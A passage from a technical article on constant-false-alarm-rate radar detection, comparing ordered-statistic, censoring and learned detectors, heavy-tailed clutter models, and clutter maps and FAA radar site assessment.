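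The case for a longer window also depends on how well ranking works at clutter edges. The formula gives a worse result there than Rohling's description, "almost ideal", suggests. At the edge of a strong storm, with half of 16 cells in rain and *k* = 12, the eight clear cells rank lowest, so the twelfth-ranked value is only the fourth-lowest of the eight rain cells. The false alarm rate is then about 3 in 1,000, three times the rate for cell averaging. With Rohling's own settings of 24 cells and *k* = 17, it is about 5 in 1,000.

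False alarms are more frequent in small storms here too. Rohling simulated a patch of clutter ten cells long with the same settings. If the rain is much stronger than clear air and fluctuates independently from cell to cell, the formula gives a false alarm rate of about 10% inside such a patch. Each of his plots shows a single simulated profile about 50 cells long, and at that rate a ten-cell patch can easily produce no false alarms. His results are more convincing for his other model, in which the clutter has a constant amplitude. In that model, the weakest rain cell is as strong as the rest, so a threshold based on it is high enough.

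Tonguz and Kassam report that Gandhi and Kassam had already found in 1988 that the false alarm rate of ordered-statistic CFAR can rise substantially at an edge unless *k* is close to *N*. Tonguz and Kassam simulated an edge at which clutter is about 30 times as strong as noise, with 24 cells and a design false alarm rate of 0.1%. The resulting rate was 2.4% for cell averaging, 1.4% for ordered-statistic CFAR with *k* = 21, and 0.4% for greatest-of CFAR. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), a survey of detectors for radar images of the ground, also lists clutter transitions as the weakness of the ordered-statistic method.

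With *N* = 16 cells and *k* raised to 16, the false alarm rate at a strong edge falls to about 6 in 100,000, nearly as low as with greatest-of CFAR. But the estimate is then the largest value in the window, so a single aircraft anywhere in it determines the threshold. With a smaller *k*, ranking ignores the top *N* − *k* readings whether they come from aircraft, which should not affect the threshold, or from the near side of a storm, which should.

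Ranking makes guard cells unnecessary, because an echo that spills into adjacent cells takes up only a couple of places at the top of the ranking. But it needs more computing than a running average. *Robust Target Detection Methods* (Chu, 2020) describes the repeated sorting as a drawback for car radars, which must work in real time on limited power.

### Removing suspect cells before averaging

A detector can also throw out suspicious cells and average the rest, which engineers call censoring. Rickard and Dillard proposed a version in 1977 that drops a fixed number of the largest values. Trimmed-mean CFAR generalizes this by dropping fixed numbers of values from both ends of the ranking. It becomes cell averaging when it drops none and ordered-statistic CFAR when it drops all but the *k*-th value.

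Averaging several values gives a steadier estimate than relying on one, but the designer still has to guess how many targets the window will contain. If the detector drops one cell and the window contains two strong targets, the remaining target raises the threshold about sevenfold. Dropping more cells gives more protection but makes the estimate noisier, and the largest values in a clean window are often ordinary clutter.

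Tonguz and Kassam tried a detector in which the number of cells kept depends on the data. It averages the *k*-th ranked value with any higher values that are no more than a set multiple of it. This limit excludes targets far above the background but keeps most ordinary clutter. With 24 cells, *k* = 20 and a limit of twice the *k*-th value, the detector found the target in 65% of trials with four interfering targets, compared with 41% for ordered-statistic CFAR with *k* = 21. Most of that gain came from lowering *k* by one, since the detector already reached 62% with *k* = 20 and a limit so tight that it was almost purely ordered-statistic.

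Prastitis's automatic censoring looks for the edge of a storm instead. It compares each cell in the window with the next and treats a large enough ratio as a change of background. It then averages only the cells that appear to share the test cell's background. The edge test is in effect a second detector inside the first, with its own threshold and false alarms. In a simulation with 16 cells and clutter 1,000 times as strong as noise, the procedure found the edge about half the time when Prastitis set the rate of false edges at 1 in 1,000. Allowing 6 in 1,000 raised that to about 90%. Each false edge removes good reference cells from the average, so allowing more of them reduces accuracy somewhat in uniform clutter.

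Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CT-CFAR*, replace the small local window with the radar's whole map of distance and speed, which contains tens of thousands of measurements. Their method works as follows:

1. Make a rough estimate of the noise level, for example from the median of the map.
2. Calculate the level that pure noise would rarely exceed, and discard every measurement above it.
3. Average what remains, and correct for the fact that discarding the top of the distribution lowers the mean.
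4. Repeat with the new estimate until it stops changing.
5. Test the strongest remaining peak. If it is a target, reconstruct its echo, subtract it from the map and test the next peak.

The subtraction comes from a radio-astronomy technique called CLEAN. It is used to remove sidelobes, the weaker false peaks that a strong target produces in other cells. Sidelobes contaminate the reference data of neighbouring cells and can also cause false alarms directly.

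Zhu and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with 20 targets and a design false alarm rate of one in a thousand. As the targets became stronger, CT-CFAR's false alarm rate remained the lowest and nearly constant, while the targets' sidelobes increased the rate of every other method. CT-CFAR also detected the most targets at most signal strengths, and greatest-of CFAR detected the fewest. Ordered-statistic and smallest-of CFAR detected more of the weakest targets because their thresholds were lower.

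The comparison slightly favors the new method. The ordered-statistic detector used the median, which is well below the rank Rohling recommended, and the trimmed-mean detector always dropped three cells from each end. The simulated background was also receiver noise at a single level across the whole map, which suits an estimate drawn from the whole map but does not include the edge of a storm. The method also performs poorly when targets are only one or two cells apart, as the paper acknowledges.

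### The price of each protection

The table compares four of these detectors, each using 16 reference cells and designed for a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The aircraft's echo fluctuates and averages 100 times the background power (20 dB). The interfering target's echo is steady at 100 times the background power, and the rain at the edge returns 100 times as much power as clear air.

| Detector | Loss in uniform clutter, relative to cell averaging | Detection, clean window | Detection, one interfering target | False alarm rate just inside the storm |
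|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell averaging | none | 81% | 21% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Greatest-of | 0.24 dB | 80% | 8% | 5 in 100,000 |
| Smallest-of | 1.8 dB | 73% | 67% | 67 in 100 |
| Ordered-statistic, *k* = 12 | 0.93 dB | 77% | 74% | 3 in 1,000 |

Some detectors try to choose among these methods automatically. Zhu and colleagues describe one that measures how widely the reference values vary and uses that spread to select which values to average, but they warn that it may become unreliable when the background is mixed. The detector has to infer the cause of the variation from the same few cells that it needs for estimating the background level.

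Each remedy protects against one violation and worsens performance when that violation is absent. Greatest-of CFAR protects a radar that mostly has to deal with weather, with little loss in performance, but it is a poor choice where aircraft fly close together. The designer needs to know which problem is more common at a particular radar, and can't learn that from 16 reference cells.

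## Constant across which backgrounds?

The four detectors in the table above are all CFAR detectors, but just inside a storm their false alarm rates range from 5 in 100,000 to 67 in 100. A false alarm rate is constant only across some family of backgrounds, and the term CFAR doesn't specify which one.

Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022), in *CFARnet*, give an exact definition. Let *z* stand for whatever is unknown about the background, such as its mean power, and let *Z*₀ be the set of target-free backgrounds that the designer wants to cover. A detector with score *S* is CFAR over that set if

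P(*S* > *γ*; *z*) is the same for every *z* in *Z*₀, for any threshold *γ*

The false-alarm rate must be the same in every background in the family at every threshold, so the scores of target-free data must have the same distribution in all of those backgrounds. The designer can then choose one threshold without knowing which of those backgrounds the detector will operate in.

Their running example is a detector that takes *N* readings and looks for a constant signal in noise of unknown strength. One possible score is the square of the readings' sum. When no target is present, doubling the noise amplitude quadruples this score. Dividing it by the sum of the squared readings, which estimates the noise, gives a score whose distribution without a target is the same at every noise level. At any single noise level, the two scores separate targets from noise about equally well, so a test in one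 environment would not show the difference.

Cell averaging keeps the false-alarm rate constant for exponential noise of any mean, provided that the reference cells share that mean. Storm edges and neighbouring aircraft break this condition, and the background can also stop being exponential.

### A change of shape

Engineers often describe such clutter with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of cells whose power exceeds *t* is

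exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1, this is the exponential distribution. Lowering the shape *k* while keeping the mean fixed makes most cells weaker and a few much stronger. At *k* = 0.5, the median cell has 24% of the mean power, compared with 69% at *k* = 1.

The mean at *k* = 0.5 is 2*λ*, so a threshold of 13.8 times the mean is 27.6*λ*. The share of cells above it is exp(−√27.6), or about 5 in a thousand, compared with the design rate of one in a million. On a radar with 4 million filter outputs per turn, false alarms would rise from 4 per turn to about 21,000 with no change in the average background.

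| Weibull shape *k* | False alarms per million cells, threshold at 13.8 times the mean | Threshold for one false alarm in a million, in multiples of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 1 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 23.5 |
| 0.7 | 600 | 33.6 |
| 0.5 | 5,200 | 95.4 |

Reference cells don't protect against this, because cell averaging uses only their mean. With 16 reference cells and the usual multiplier of 21.94, the false alarm rate at *k* = 0.5 is again about 5 in a thousand, which is 5,000 times the intended rate. The detector is still CFAR in a narrow sense, because the clutter level cancels whatever the shape. For a given shape, the rate is the same in strong and weak clutter, but if the shape varies from place to place, the rate varies with it.

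Over exponential noise of known mean, a threshold set for the worst shape, at 95.4 times the mean, would detect the fluctuating 20 dB aircraft in 39% of looks instead of 87%. Some detectors therefore assume a more flexible distribution and fit its shape as well as its level. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of detectors for radar images, lists one built on the K-distribution for spiky sea clutter and another built on the generalised gamma distribution for high-resolution sea clutter. The shape is hard to estimate because it shows mainly in the rare strong echoes, and a small reference window contains few of those.

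### Why the sea has a heavy tail

A large patch of sea, like rain, reflects from so many points that the reflected power follows an exponential distribution. But ocean swell is often more than 100 metres from crest to crest, and a modern radar may have range cells 15 metres long, so one cell can hold a rough crest and another a smooth trough. Each cell still contains many small reflectors, so its power still follows an exponential distribution, but the mean differs from cell to cell.

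Engineers call the fast fluctuation "speckle" and the varying local mean "texture". The compound-Gaussian model combines the two. *Correlated Non-Coherent Radar Detection for Gamma-Fluctuating Targets in Compound Clutter* (2021) builds this model by treating the mean power in the ordinary clutter formula as a random variable. If that variable follows a gamma distribution, the result is the K-distribution.

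Cells with strong texture produce most of the false alarms. Where the local mean is three times the overall mean, a threshold of 13.8 times the overall mean is only 4.6 times the local mean, and 1% of echoes cross it. Quiet cells can't offset this, since their false alarm rate was already close to zero.

The Weibull example is one case of the model, because a gamma texture with shape 0.5 produces exactly the Weibull distribution with *k* = 0.5. *Optimal Design of the Adaptive Normalized Matched Filter Detector* (2015) simulates K-distributed clutter with that shape. A milder texture with shape 1 still gives about 2 false alarms per thousand.

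How much this hurts cell averaging depends on how quickly the texture changes across the sea. Texture that is nearly the same throughout the reference window acts as a change of level and cancels, but it does not cancel if each cell has its own texture.

### Cancelling the level within a single cell

A radar can avoid relying on the neighbours' level by comparing a cell's echoes with one another. It sends several pulses at each cell in quick succession, and the texture hardly changes between them. A target moving at a given speed shifts the phase of its echo by a fixed step from each pulse to the next, so the designer knows what pattern to look for. The normalised matched filter measures how well the echoes fit that pattern. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, write its score as

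|*p*ᴴ*Σ*⁻¹*z*|² / ((*p*ᴴ*Σ*⁻¹*p*)(*z*ᴴ*Σ*⁻¹*z*))

*z* is the list of *m* echoes from one cell, and *p* is the target's pattern. The matrix *Σ* describes how background echoes correlate from pulse to pulse, and the superscript H denotes the conjugate transpose. Multiplying by *Σ*⁻¹ removes the correlation, so the background fits every pattern equally well on average. The score is then the share of the cell's energy that fits the target's pattern, a number between 0 and 1.

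Doubling every echo multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by four, which leaves the score alone. A spike in the texture therefore has no effect, even if no other cell shares it. Once the correlation is gone, the background's echoes form a vector pointing in a random direction, and the chance that its score exceeds a threshold *λ* is

*f* = (1 − *λ*)^(*m* − 1)

This formula includes neither the level nor the correlation. With 16 pulses, a threshold of 0.60 gives one false alarm in a million in both exponential noise and very spiky clutter.

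That is a much larger family than cell averaging covers, but the result assumes that *Σ* is known. In practice the radar estimates *Σ* from reference cells, and an ordinary average gives a few strong cells most of the weight. Tyler's estimator divides each reference cell's contribution by that cell's energy, so strong cells get no extra weight.

Rouzoumka and colleagues point out that the receiver's own noise spoils the cancellation because it does not grow with the texture. The radar receives mostly uncorrelated receiver noise in a trough and mostly correlated clutter on a crest, so no single *Σ* fits both. *Robust Burg Estimation of Radar Scatter Matrix for Autoregressive structured SIRV* (2016) measured how far the false alarm rate moved at one fixed threshold and found only a small effect from receiver noise. Targets among the reference cells did break the CFAR property, especially for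 estimators without protection against outliers, among which the paper lists the fixed-point estimator, also known as Tyler's. Tyler's estimator ignores how strong a reference cell is, but that does not help when the cell has the wrong pattern. For the same reason, the false alarm rate changes when clutter in the reference cells is correlated differently from clutter in the test cell, a problem that *Impact of covariance mismatched training samples on constant false alarm rate detectors* (2020) studies.

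Careful papers state which part of the background their guarantee covers. *RIS-aided Radar Detection Architectures with Application to Low-RCS Targets* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) splits the background of its stealth-aircraft detectors into power and correlation structure. It proves that the false alarm rate does not depend on the power. For the correlation structure, it proves only that each detector's score stays below a second score, whose distribution without a target is the same for every correlation structure. A designer could use that bound to choose a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within the permitted limit, but the actual rate might be far lower in some backgrounds, and the detector would then miss more targets there. *On the Asymptotic Performance of Diagonally Loaded Detectors for Large Arrays* (2025) achieves a false alarm rate of exp(−*τ*) at threshold *τ* for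 any correlation structure, but only in the limit of a large array.

### What a trained network holds constant

All these guarantees start from a formula for the background. A neural network can learn from examples instead, but ordinary training does nothing to keep its false alarm rate constant. Diskin, Okun and Wiesel (2022), in *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate*, simulated a wide range of detection problems. Learned detectors were usually about as accurate as classical ones, but in most experiments their false alarm rates varied significantly between backgrounds.

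*CFARnet* explains why. Training minimises the average error over randomly drawn environments, some with targets and some without. With enough data, the network approaches the detector that is best on average. Diskin and colleagues prove that, for long records and weak signals, this detector's score equals a classical CFAR score plus a term that depends on the environment. In the running example, this term is the logarithm of the noise power, apart from a constant.

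That term is sensible because a detector that minimises average error should raise alarms more readily where the noise is strong. In a quiet environment, a typical target would stand out clearly, so a borderline reading is probably noise. In a noisy environment, a borderline reading is about what a typical target would produce.

If the noise doubles in amplitude, the extra term rises by log 4, or about 1.4. A threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate in the quiet environment gives 2.2% in the noisy one. Over an even mix of the two, the average is 1.6%, which matches neither environment's rate. If the detector later runs only in the noisy environment, its overall rate rises to 2.2%, although neither environment has changed and the network still works as trained.

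ROC curves don't show how a detector with a fixed threshold performs when the background changes. A ROC curve plots detection probability against false alarm rate as the threshold varies, so comparing ROC curves across environments assumes that somebody resets the threshold in each one.

### Training for a constant rate

CFARnet adds a penalty to the training objective:

1. Pick two target-free environments at random, for example two noise levels, and simulate many samples from each.
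2. Score all the samples with the network.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of scores are.
4. Add that distance, multiplied by a weight, to the usual penalty for wrong answers, and adjust the network to reduce the total.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar scores are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. It is zero only if the two distributions match. When computed over all scores, it mostly reflects ordinary ones, but false alarms come from the highest. Diskin and colleagues therefore generate 10,000 samples during training and compare only the 500 highest scores. They also found training unstable when the penalty applied from the start, so they introduced it after a number of steps.

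The penalty applies only to target-free data. Diskin and colleagues relate it to work on fairness in machine learning, where a classifier may have to treat several groups alike. A fairness rule such as "equalized odds" requires equal error rates across groups for both classes, while CFAR lets the detection probability vary.

In theory the constraint need not reduce detection performance. Under some technical conditions, with long records and weak signals, the best detector that satisfies it is the classical generalised likelihood ratio test, which estimates the unknown quantities and then compares the two hypotheses. With short records there is a trade-off. In an experiment where noise readings were correlated to an unknown degree, CFARnet was slightly less accurate than the same network without the penalty when both had their thresholds reset for each environment. With one threshold that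 kept false alarms at or below 1% in every environment, CFARnet detected more targets at every degree of correlation, because the unpenalised network needed a threshold high enough for its worst environment and so missed targets in the others.

In a harder experiment, the correlation was completely unknown, and 20 target-free reference samples were available. The table gives detection probabilities for five randomly drawn backgrounds, with false alarms limited to 1%. Kelly's detector is a classical method whose false alarm rate does not depend on the correlation.

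| Background | Kelly's detector | Network without the penalty | CFARnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 38% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 87% |
| 3 | 84% | 65% | 85% |
| 4 | 11% | 13% | 8% |
| 5 | 64% | 45% | 67% |

CFARnet gains up to 22 percentage points over the unpenalised network, but no more than 3 over Kelly's detector, which already had a constant false-alarm rate. So the network adds little where a good classical formula exists. It helps more where the formula is slow to compute. In noise with occasional large outliers, the exact classical test took 25 milliseconds to process a test set of 10,000 samples, while CFARnet took 0.8 milliseconds and was nearly as accurate.

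The method needs a simulator that can produce any environment on demand, and it can equalise false alarm rates only across environments that the simulator covers. Diskin and colleagues tested it at a false alarm rate of 1% and say that much lower rates require large batches. At a rate of one in a million, only about one in every hundred batches of 10,000 target-free samples would contain a false alarm, so there would be almost no false alarms for the penalty to compare across environments.

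Another approach is to restrict the network so that its target-free scores follow a known distribution. *A Novel Radar Constant False Alarm Rate Detection Algorithm Based on VAMP* (2025) turns the steps of an existing signal-recovery algorithm into network layers and learns some of their settings. The network adds no further nonlinear steps, so the errors in the recovered signal remain Gaussian, as in the original algorithm. The detector needs only an estimate of their variance to calculate a threshold, so its false-alarm guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

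### Learned detectors in real clutter

In most of the newest radar work, researchers score target-free data and set the threshold so that the desired share of scores exceeds it, rather than training for a constant false-alarm rate or deriving one. Rouzoumka and colleagues do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. They trained it on clutter alone and used the reconstruction error as the score, since a target should be harder to reconstruct. In simulated heavy-tailed clutter with receiver noise, the autoencoder needed about 2 to 3 dB less signal than the normalised matched filter with Tyler's estimator.

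On recordings of the sea off South Africa, the order reversed, and the autoencoder needed a stronger signal than the classical detector to detect a target. It was "clearly miscalibrated", but improved once the researchers used neighbouring range cells to even out the power and remove the correlation in its input. Combining its score with that of the normalised matched filter then reduced the required signal strength by 1 to 2 dB on one recording and 0.5 to 1 dB on the other, compared with the best classical detector. Squared reconstruction error tends to grow with the strength of the input, which is probably why the network needed the same normalisation as any other radar detector.

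Other recent results come from detectors fitted to one background at a time. In *Radar Detection through Rectified Flow Matching*, Meena, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026) trained a network to map clutter to standard Gaussian noise and flagged inputs that landed too far from the centre. They used separate training data for each type of noise and set the threshold on 10,000 target-free samples. In heavy-tailed clutter, the network was somewhat worse than the normalised matched filter with Tyler's estimator for weak targets and slightly better for strong ones, while running about 90 times as fast. *Background-Guided Training of Intelligent Radar Target Detectors Under Incomplete Label Supervision* (2026) reports similar detection probabilities in four sea states at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, but with a separately trained detector for each sea state. This is good evidence that the training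 method works in all four, but it doesn't show how the calm-water detector would perform in a storm.

*Hermitian Positive Definite Neural Networks for Matrix-CFAR Geometric Signal Detection* (Chen, Sato and Peng, 2026) comes closer to testing transfer. The network estimates a typical correlation matrix from several range cells, and the detector raises an alarm if the test cell's matrix is too far from it. The researchers trained the network only on simulated compound-Gaussian clutter and applied it to real sea clutter without retraining. Of six versions with different measures of distance, three detected more targets than their classical counterparts, two did about as well and one did worse. But the researchers reset the threshold using 10,000 blocks of the real data, and tested on artificial targets added to blocks from the same recording. The network's ability to separate targets from clutter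 transferred, but the experiment did not test whether a threshold set on simulated clutter would have kept its false alarm rate at sea.

Resetting the threshold works as long as the operator has target-free data from the current background and notices when it changes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) addresses the case where clutter changes after deployment and the operator has only unlabelled echoes. According to the paper, detectors with the same training data and design may make the same errors after a shift, so their agreement can be misleading.

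### One average, many environments

An average false alarm rate can hide large differences even without any training. Ghatak (2025), in *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers*, considers a radar surrounded by randomly placed sources of interference, such as the radars of other cars. The radar's false alarm rate depends on how those sources are laid out. An average of 10% could mean that every radar has a rate of 10%, or that a tenth of them raise false alarms constantly and the rest never do.

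In Ghatak's simulations, one threshold gave an average false alarm rate of 17%, but more than 60% of radars had a higher rate. At another operating point, the average was 29%, but the best fifth of radars had rates of 0.5% or less and the worst fifth had rates above 60%. Detection probability varied less between radars. When it averaged 90%, four-fifths of the radars exceeded 83%.

Ghatak concludes that designers should specify a confidence region, for example a false alarm rate that 90% of radars will not exceed, instead of one constant rate. Calculating this exactly is intractable in his model, so he derives a bound from the average rate *p* and its variance *V* across layouts. The share of radars with a false alarm rate of *t* or more, for *t* above *p*, is at most

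*V* / (*V* + (*t* − *p*)²)

If the rate averages 1% across layouts with a standard deviation of 1%, at most a fifth of radars can have a rate of 3% or higher. This bound holds for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so it would also apply to a detector installed at many sites or serving many groups of users.

The simulations are weaker evidence against CFAR than Ghatak suggests. His radar compares the total received power with a fixed threshold and has no reference cells, so part of the spread comes from variation in background level that cell averaging is designed to remove. His false alarm rates are also far above those of a working surveillance radar. But the same arithmetic applies to any variation an adaptive threshold doesn't remove, such as differences in the shape of the clutter distribution. To use the bound, an operator needs both the average and the variance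 of the false alarm rate, which requires measuring the rate separately in many environments.

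## Clutter maps and site assessment

An air traffic radar usually stays in one place for many years, as do most of the hills, buildings and trees around it. Engineers can measure the clutter they produce before choosing the site, and the radar can measure it again on every turn of its antenna. The radar can then use each cell's past readings as the reference data for that cell, so it doesn't have to assume that neighbouring cells have the same background.

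### Choosing a site

The FAA's *Primary/Secondary En Route Radar Siting Handbook* (1983) describes how to choose sites for long-range radars that follow aircraft between airports. Planners start from the navigation points where controllers need to see aircraft. They draw a circle around each point on a map, with a radius equal to the range at which the radar can detect the smallest aircraft of interest, and look for land where all the circles overlap. They then rule out land directly beneath airways, because the radar cannot detect aircraft at steep angles above it.

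For the remaining area, the planners collect topographic maps, aerial photographs and climate records. The climate records matter partly because temperature inversions, where warm air lies above cooler air, bend the beam and change what the radar can detect. The planners then visit the available properties with a hand level, a compass and a checklist. They note obstacles on the horizon, reflecting surfaces, visible roads and railways, and ground likely to cause severe clutter. They also estimate how the area will develop over the next ten years. This should leave two or three candidate sites.

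For the full survey, a team builds a scaffold to the height of the planned antenna and measures the elevation angle of the horizon in every direction, to about 0.02 degrees. Planners use these angles to calculate how high an aircraft must fly to be visible at each navigation point. The handbook's example is a site at Beach, North Dakota. One navigation point is 140 nautical miles from the site at 10,000 feet, but the horizon hides everything at that distance below about 14,900 feet. By the handbook's rule, the horizon hides two of the eight points from an antenna at the surveyed height, and two more are doubtful.

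Clutter needs a separate analysis. The handbook ranks readings from a mobile radar at the site as the best source of data, followed by readings from an existing radar nearby and then theoretical predictions. It defines an aircraft as detectable if its echo is no more than 23 dB weaker than the clutter, so the radar's speed filters must be able to pick out an echo from clutter up to 200 times as strong. If clutter would obscure too much of the airspace, the planners can change the antenna's height, mask or remove strong reflectors, or choose another site.

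The FAA's *Siting Criteria for Terminal Doppler Weather Radar (TDWR)* (2024) covers radars that warn airports of microbursts, which are small, short-lived downdraughts that spread strong winds along the ground. These radars must scan very low, where clutter is worst. The preferred site is 8 to 12.4 nautical miles from the airport, ideally behind a ridge that shields the radar from ground clutter without blocking its view of the air above the runways. Filters weaken the ground echoes by 35 to 50 dB. The radar also stores a map of the clutter that usually remains in each cell after filtering, and flags any reading that doesn't exceed it.

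Even a careful survey can miss something, so the order allows the FAA to delay commissioning until the installed radar is shown to provide valid information. If the radar fails, the FAA has to correct the cause, move the radar or remove it. Similarly, an operator might try out an AI monitor on local traffic before putting it into service.

### Why terrain tables predict single sites poorly

The best evidence for measuring each site comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which recorded ground clutter across North America from late 1979 to late 1984. *Low-Angle X-Band Radar Ground Clutter Spatial Amplitude Statistics* (Billingsley, 2002) reports the first phase. A truck carried an X-band radar (wavelength about 3 centimetres) with a 50-foot mast to 106 sites and spent about half a day at each, recording echoes from all directions. In the second phase, a larger radar spent about two weeks at each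 of 42 sites and measured clutter at five frequencies.

Billingsley selected 2,177 patches of visible ground from 96 of the first-phase sites, with a median area of about 5 square kilometres per patch. He classified each one from aerial photographs and maps. Clutter was stronger on steeper ground, and the typical average strength of a patch varied by 11 dB, or a factor of about 13, across six classes of terrain. But patches within a class varied widely and neighbouring classes overlapped heavily, so knowing that a radar overlooks rolling farmland gives only a rough idea of the clutter there.

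The angle at which the radar looked down on the ground had a larger effect, even though it was usually less than 1.5 degrees in low-relief country. At the smallest angles, trees, buildings and the tops of rises produce strong echoes and cast shadows behind them, so strong cells lie among cells with no measurable echo. At steeper angles, the shadows shrink, the average clutter rises and the cells become more alike. Part of this effect may come from the terrain, because steep country tends to have higher places to put a radar.

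The angle also affects the shape of the distribution. At Gull Lake West in Manitoba, the radar looked down from a ridge about 100 feet high on a level, forested wetland, at an angle of about one degree. Every cell in two patches of that forest returned a measurable echo, and the echo power nearly followed the exponential distribution that the usual CFAR multiplier is based on. Most other patches had a much wider spread, which implies more false alarms than the design rate for a detector that measures only the mean.

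As radar frequency rises, clutter can become much weaker in forest and much stronger in farmland, according to *Multifrequency measurements of radar ground clutter at 42 sites* (1991). A ranking of sites by clutter strength at one frequency may therefore not hold at another.

A generic model averages over this variation before anyone calculates a radar's performance. Suppose half the cells at a site are in shadow, with only receiver noise, and the other half have clutter 100 times as strong. The average is about 50 times the noise, so a threshold of 13.8 times the average is about 700 times the noise. In the clutter, that threshold is only seven times the local mean, so the false alarm rate is about one in a thousand instead of one in a million. In the shadows, the radar misses any aircraft whose echo is less than 700 times the noise.

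Billingsley used digital elevation data to work out which patches of ground a radar can see, then applied the statistics for each patch's terrain and angle. This predicts the broad pattern at a site, but not which cells within a patch will return strong clutter. He found it very difficult to predict that detail and relatively easy to use measured data instead.

Lin and Reilly (1997), in *A Site-Specific Model of Radar Terrain Backscatter and Shadowing*, add the atmosphere to the calculation. They modelled a ship's radar off Saudi Arabia when a layer of air about 1,000 feet deep was trapping the beam near the surface. With the ship 70 nautical miles offshore, the beam reached a strip of land about 20 miles wide. When they moved the ship 25 miles further out, the beam reached land up to 75 miles from the coast, because some rays now bounced off the sea and over the nearer ground. A table of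 terrain types would not predict this increase in clutter with distance. A survey on a single day can also mislead, since the clutter may look quite different when the air changes.

### A running average for every cell

A clutter map avoids the need to predict each cell by measuring it continually. For every cell the radar stores an average, *Z*, and on each turn of the antenna it does the following:

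1. Measure the power *X* in the cell.
2. Raise an alarm if *X* is greater than *T* times the stored average.
3. Update the average: *Z*(new) = (1 − *w*)*Z*(old) + *wX*.

The comparison comes before the update, so a reading cannot raise its own threshold. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. With *w* = 1/8, the latest reading makes up an eighth of the average, and its share then shrinks by an eighth each turn, halving about every five turns.

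Nitzberg (1986), in *Clutter Map CFAR Analysis*, worked out how such a detector performs. The derivation follows the one for cell averaging, with past turns in place of neighbouring cells. If the readings are independent and exponentially distributed with the same mean, each past turn contributes one factor to the false alarm rate:

*f* = 1/(1 + *Tw*) × 1/(1 + *Tw*(1 − *w*)) × 1/(1 + *Tw*(1 − *w*)²) × …

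The mean again cancels, separately in each cell. The product is infinite, but its factors approach 1 as the readings get older. *Numerically Efficient Calculations of Clutter Map CFAR Performance* gives an equivalent expression that converges faster.

An ordinary average of *N* readings has 1/*N* of the variance of a single reading. For the running average the fraction is *w*/(2 − *w*), so it is as steady as an ordinary average of (2 − *w*)/*w* readings, or 15 readings when *w* = 1/8. At that weight, the multiplier for one false alarm in a million is 20.95, and the radar detects a fluctuating aircraft averaging 20 dB above the background in 81% of looks, the same rate as when it averages 16 neighbouring cells.

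Maps are especially useful against stationary clutter. Speed filters remove echoes from anything that isn't moving toward or away from the radar, which includes both the ground and an aircraft flying across the beam. In an example from the FAA handbook, an aircraft flying at 400 knots disappears for about 40 seconds as it passes 55 nautical miles from the radar, when the longest tolerable gap is 24 seconds. With a map, the radar can keep the stationary echoes and compare each one with what that cell usually returns, so the aircraft is visible wherever its echo is strong enough compared with that of the ground beneath it.

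The map still records only the average echo power in each cell. A building may return almost the same power on every turn, so a threshold of 21 times its average echo is far higher than necessary, and the radar misses aircraft it would detect with a lower one. Conversely, a cell that is usually quiet but occasionally produces a very strong echo will raise more false alarms than the formula predicts.

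### After a sudden rise

Suppose the background in a cell becomes ten times as strong between one turn and the next. The map still holds the old average, so the threshold is only about twice the new mean. With *w* = 1/8, the false alarm rate is 14% on the first turn. It falls to 5% on the second and 2% on the third as new readings enter the average. After six updates it is below one in a thousand, and after 15 it is still about ten times the design rate. Each affected cell produces an average of 0.22 false alarms over the transition, so a change across 10,000 cells would produce about 2,200.

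A sudden fall in the background causes missed targets instead. If the background drops to a tenth of its former level, the threshold is at first ten times too high, and the radar detects an aircraft 20 dB above the new background in only 14% of looks. Nobody sees an unusual number of alarms during this time.

A smaller weight gives a steadier average and allows a lower multiplier, but the map takes longer to adjust. The table compares three weights, all designed for one false alarm in a million. The hovering target in the last column has a steady echo 100 times the background.

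| Weight *w* | Equivalent number of turns | Multiplier *T* | False alarm rate on the first turn after a tenfold rise | Updates until the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Turns on which a hovering target raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 15 | 20.95 | 14% | 6 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 31 | 17.06 | 19% | 11 | 1 |
| 1/32 | 63 | 15.37 | 22% | 20 | 2 |

On the ASR-9, six updates take about half a minute and 20 take more than a minute and a half.

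### How a target disappears into its own map

The last column of the table follows from the update rule. When a helicopter starts to hover in a cell, its first echo is 100 times the background and clears the threshold. With *w* = 1/8, that reading raises the stored average from 1 to about 13, which puts the threshold on the next turn at about 280. The helicopter's echo is still 100, so it raises no alarm. A stronger echo would also be missed on the second turn, because the first reading adds 20.95/8, or about 2.6, times the echo's power to the next threshold.

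Fluctuating echoes disappear more gradually than steady ones. If an aircraft averaging 20 dB above the background stays in one cell, the radar has an 81% chance of detecting it on the first turn, 23% on the second, 7% on the third and 2% on the fourth. The chance eventually falls to one in a million, because the map comes to treat the aircraft as the cell's normal background.

An aircraft doesn't have to hover to stay in one cell. At 20 nautical miles, an ASR-9 cell is about half a mile wide but only a sixteenth of a mile deep. An aircraft flying at 100 knots directly towards the radar passes through two cells per turn of the antenna, but one flying across the beam can stay in the same cell for nearly four turns.

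An aircraft also leaves raised thresholds in the cells it has crossed. Suppose an aircraft with a steady echo 100 times the background spends one turn in a cell, and a second aircraft enters that cell 15 turns later. The radar detects the second aircraft in about 55% of looks instead of 81%.

Leaving any reading that raised an alarm out of the average would keep the helicopter visible, but it would also stop the map from adjusting to a large permanent change. A new building with an echo 1,000 times as strong as the old background would raise an alarm on almost every turn, so its readings would almost never enter the map, and the false alarms would continue until someone intervened. The radar can't distinguish a motionless target from new clutter using one cell's readings alone.

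### Past readings or neighbouring cells

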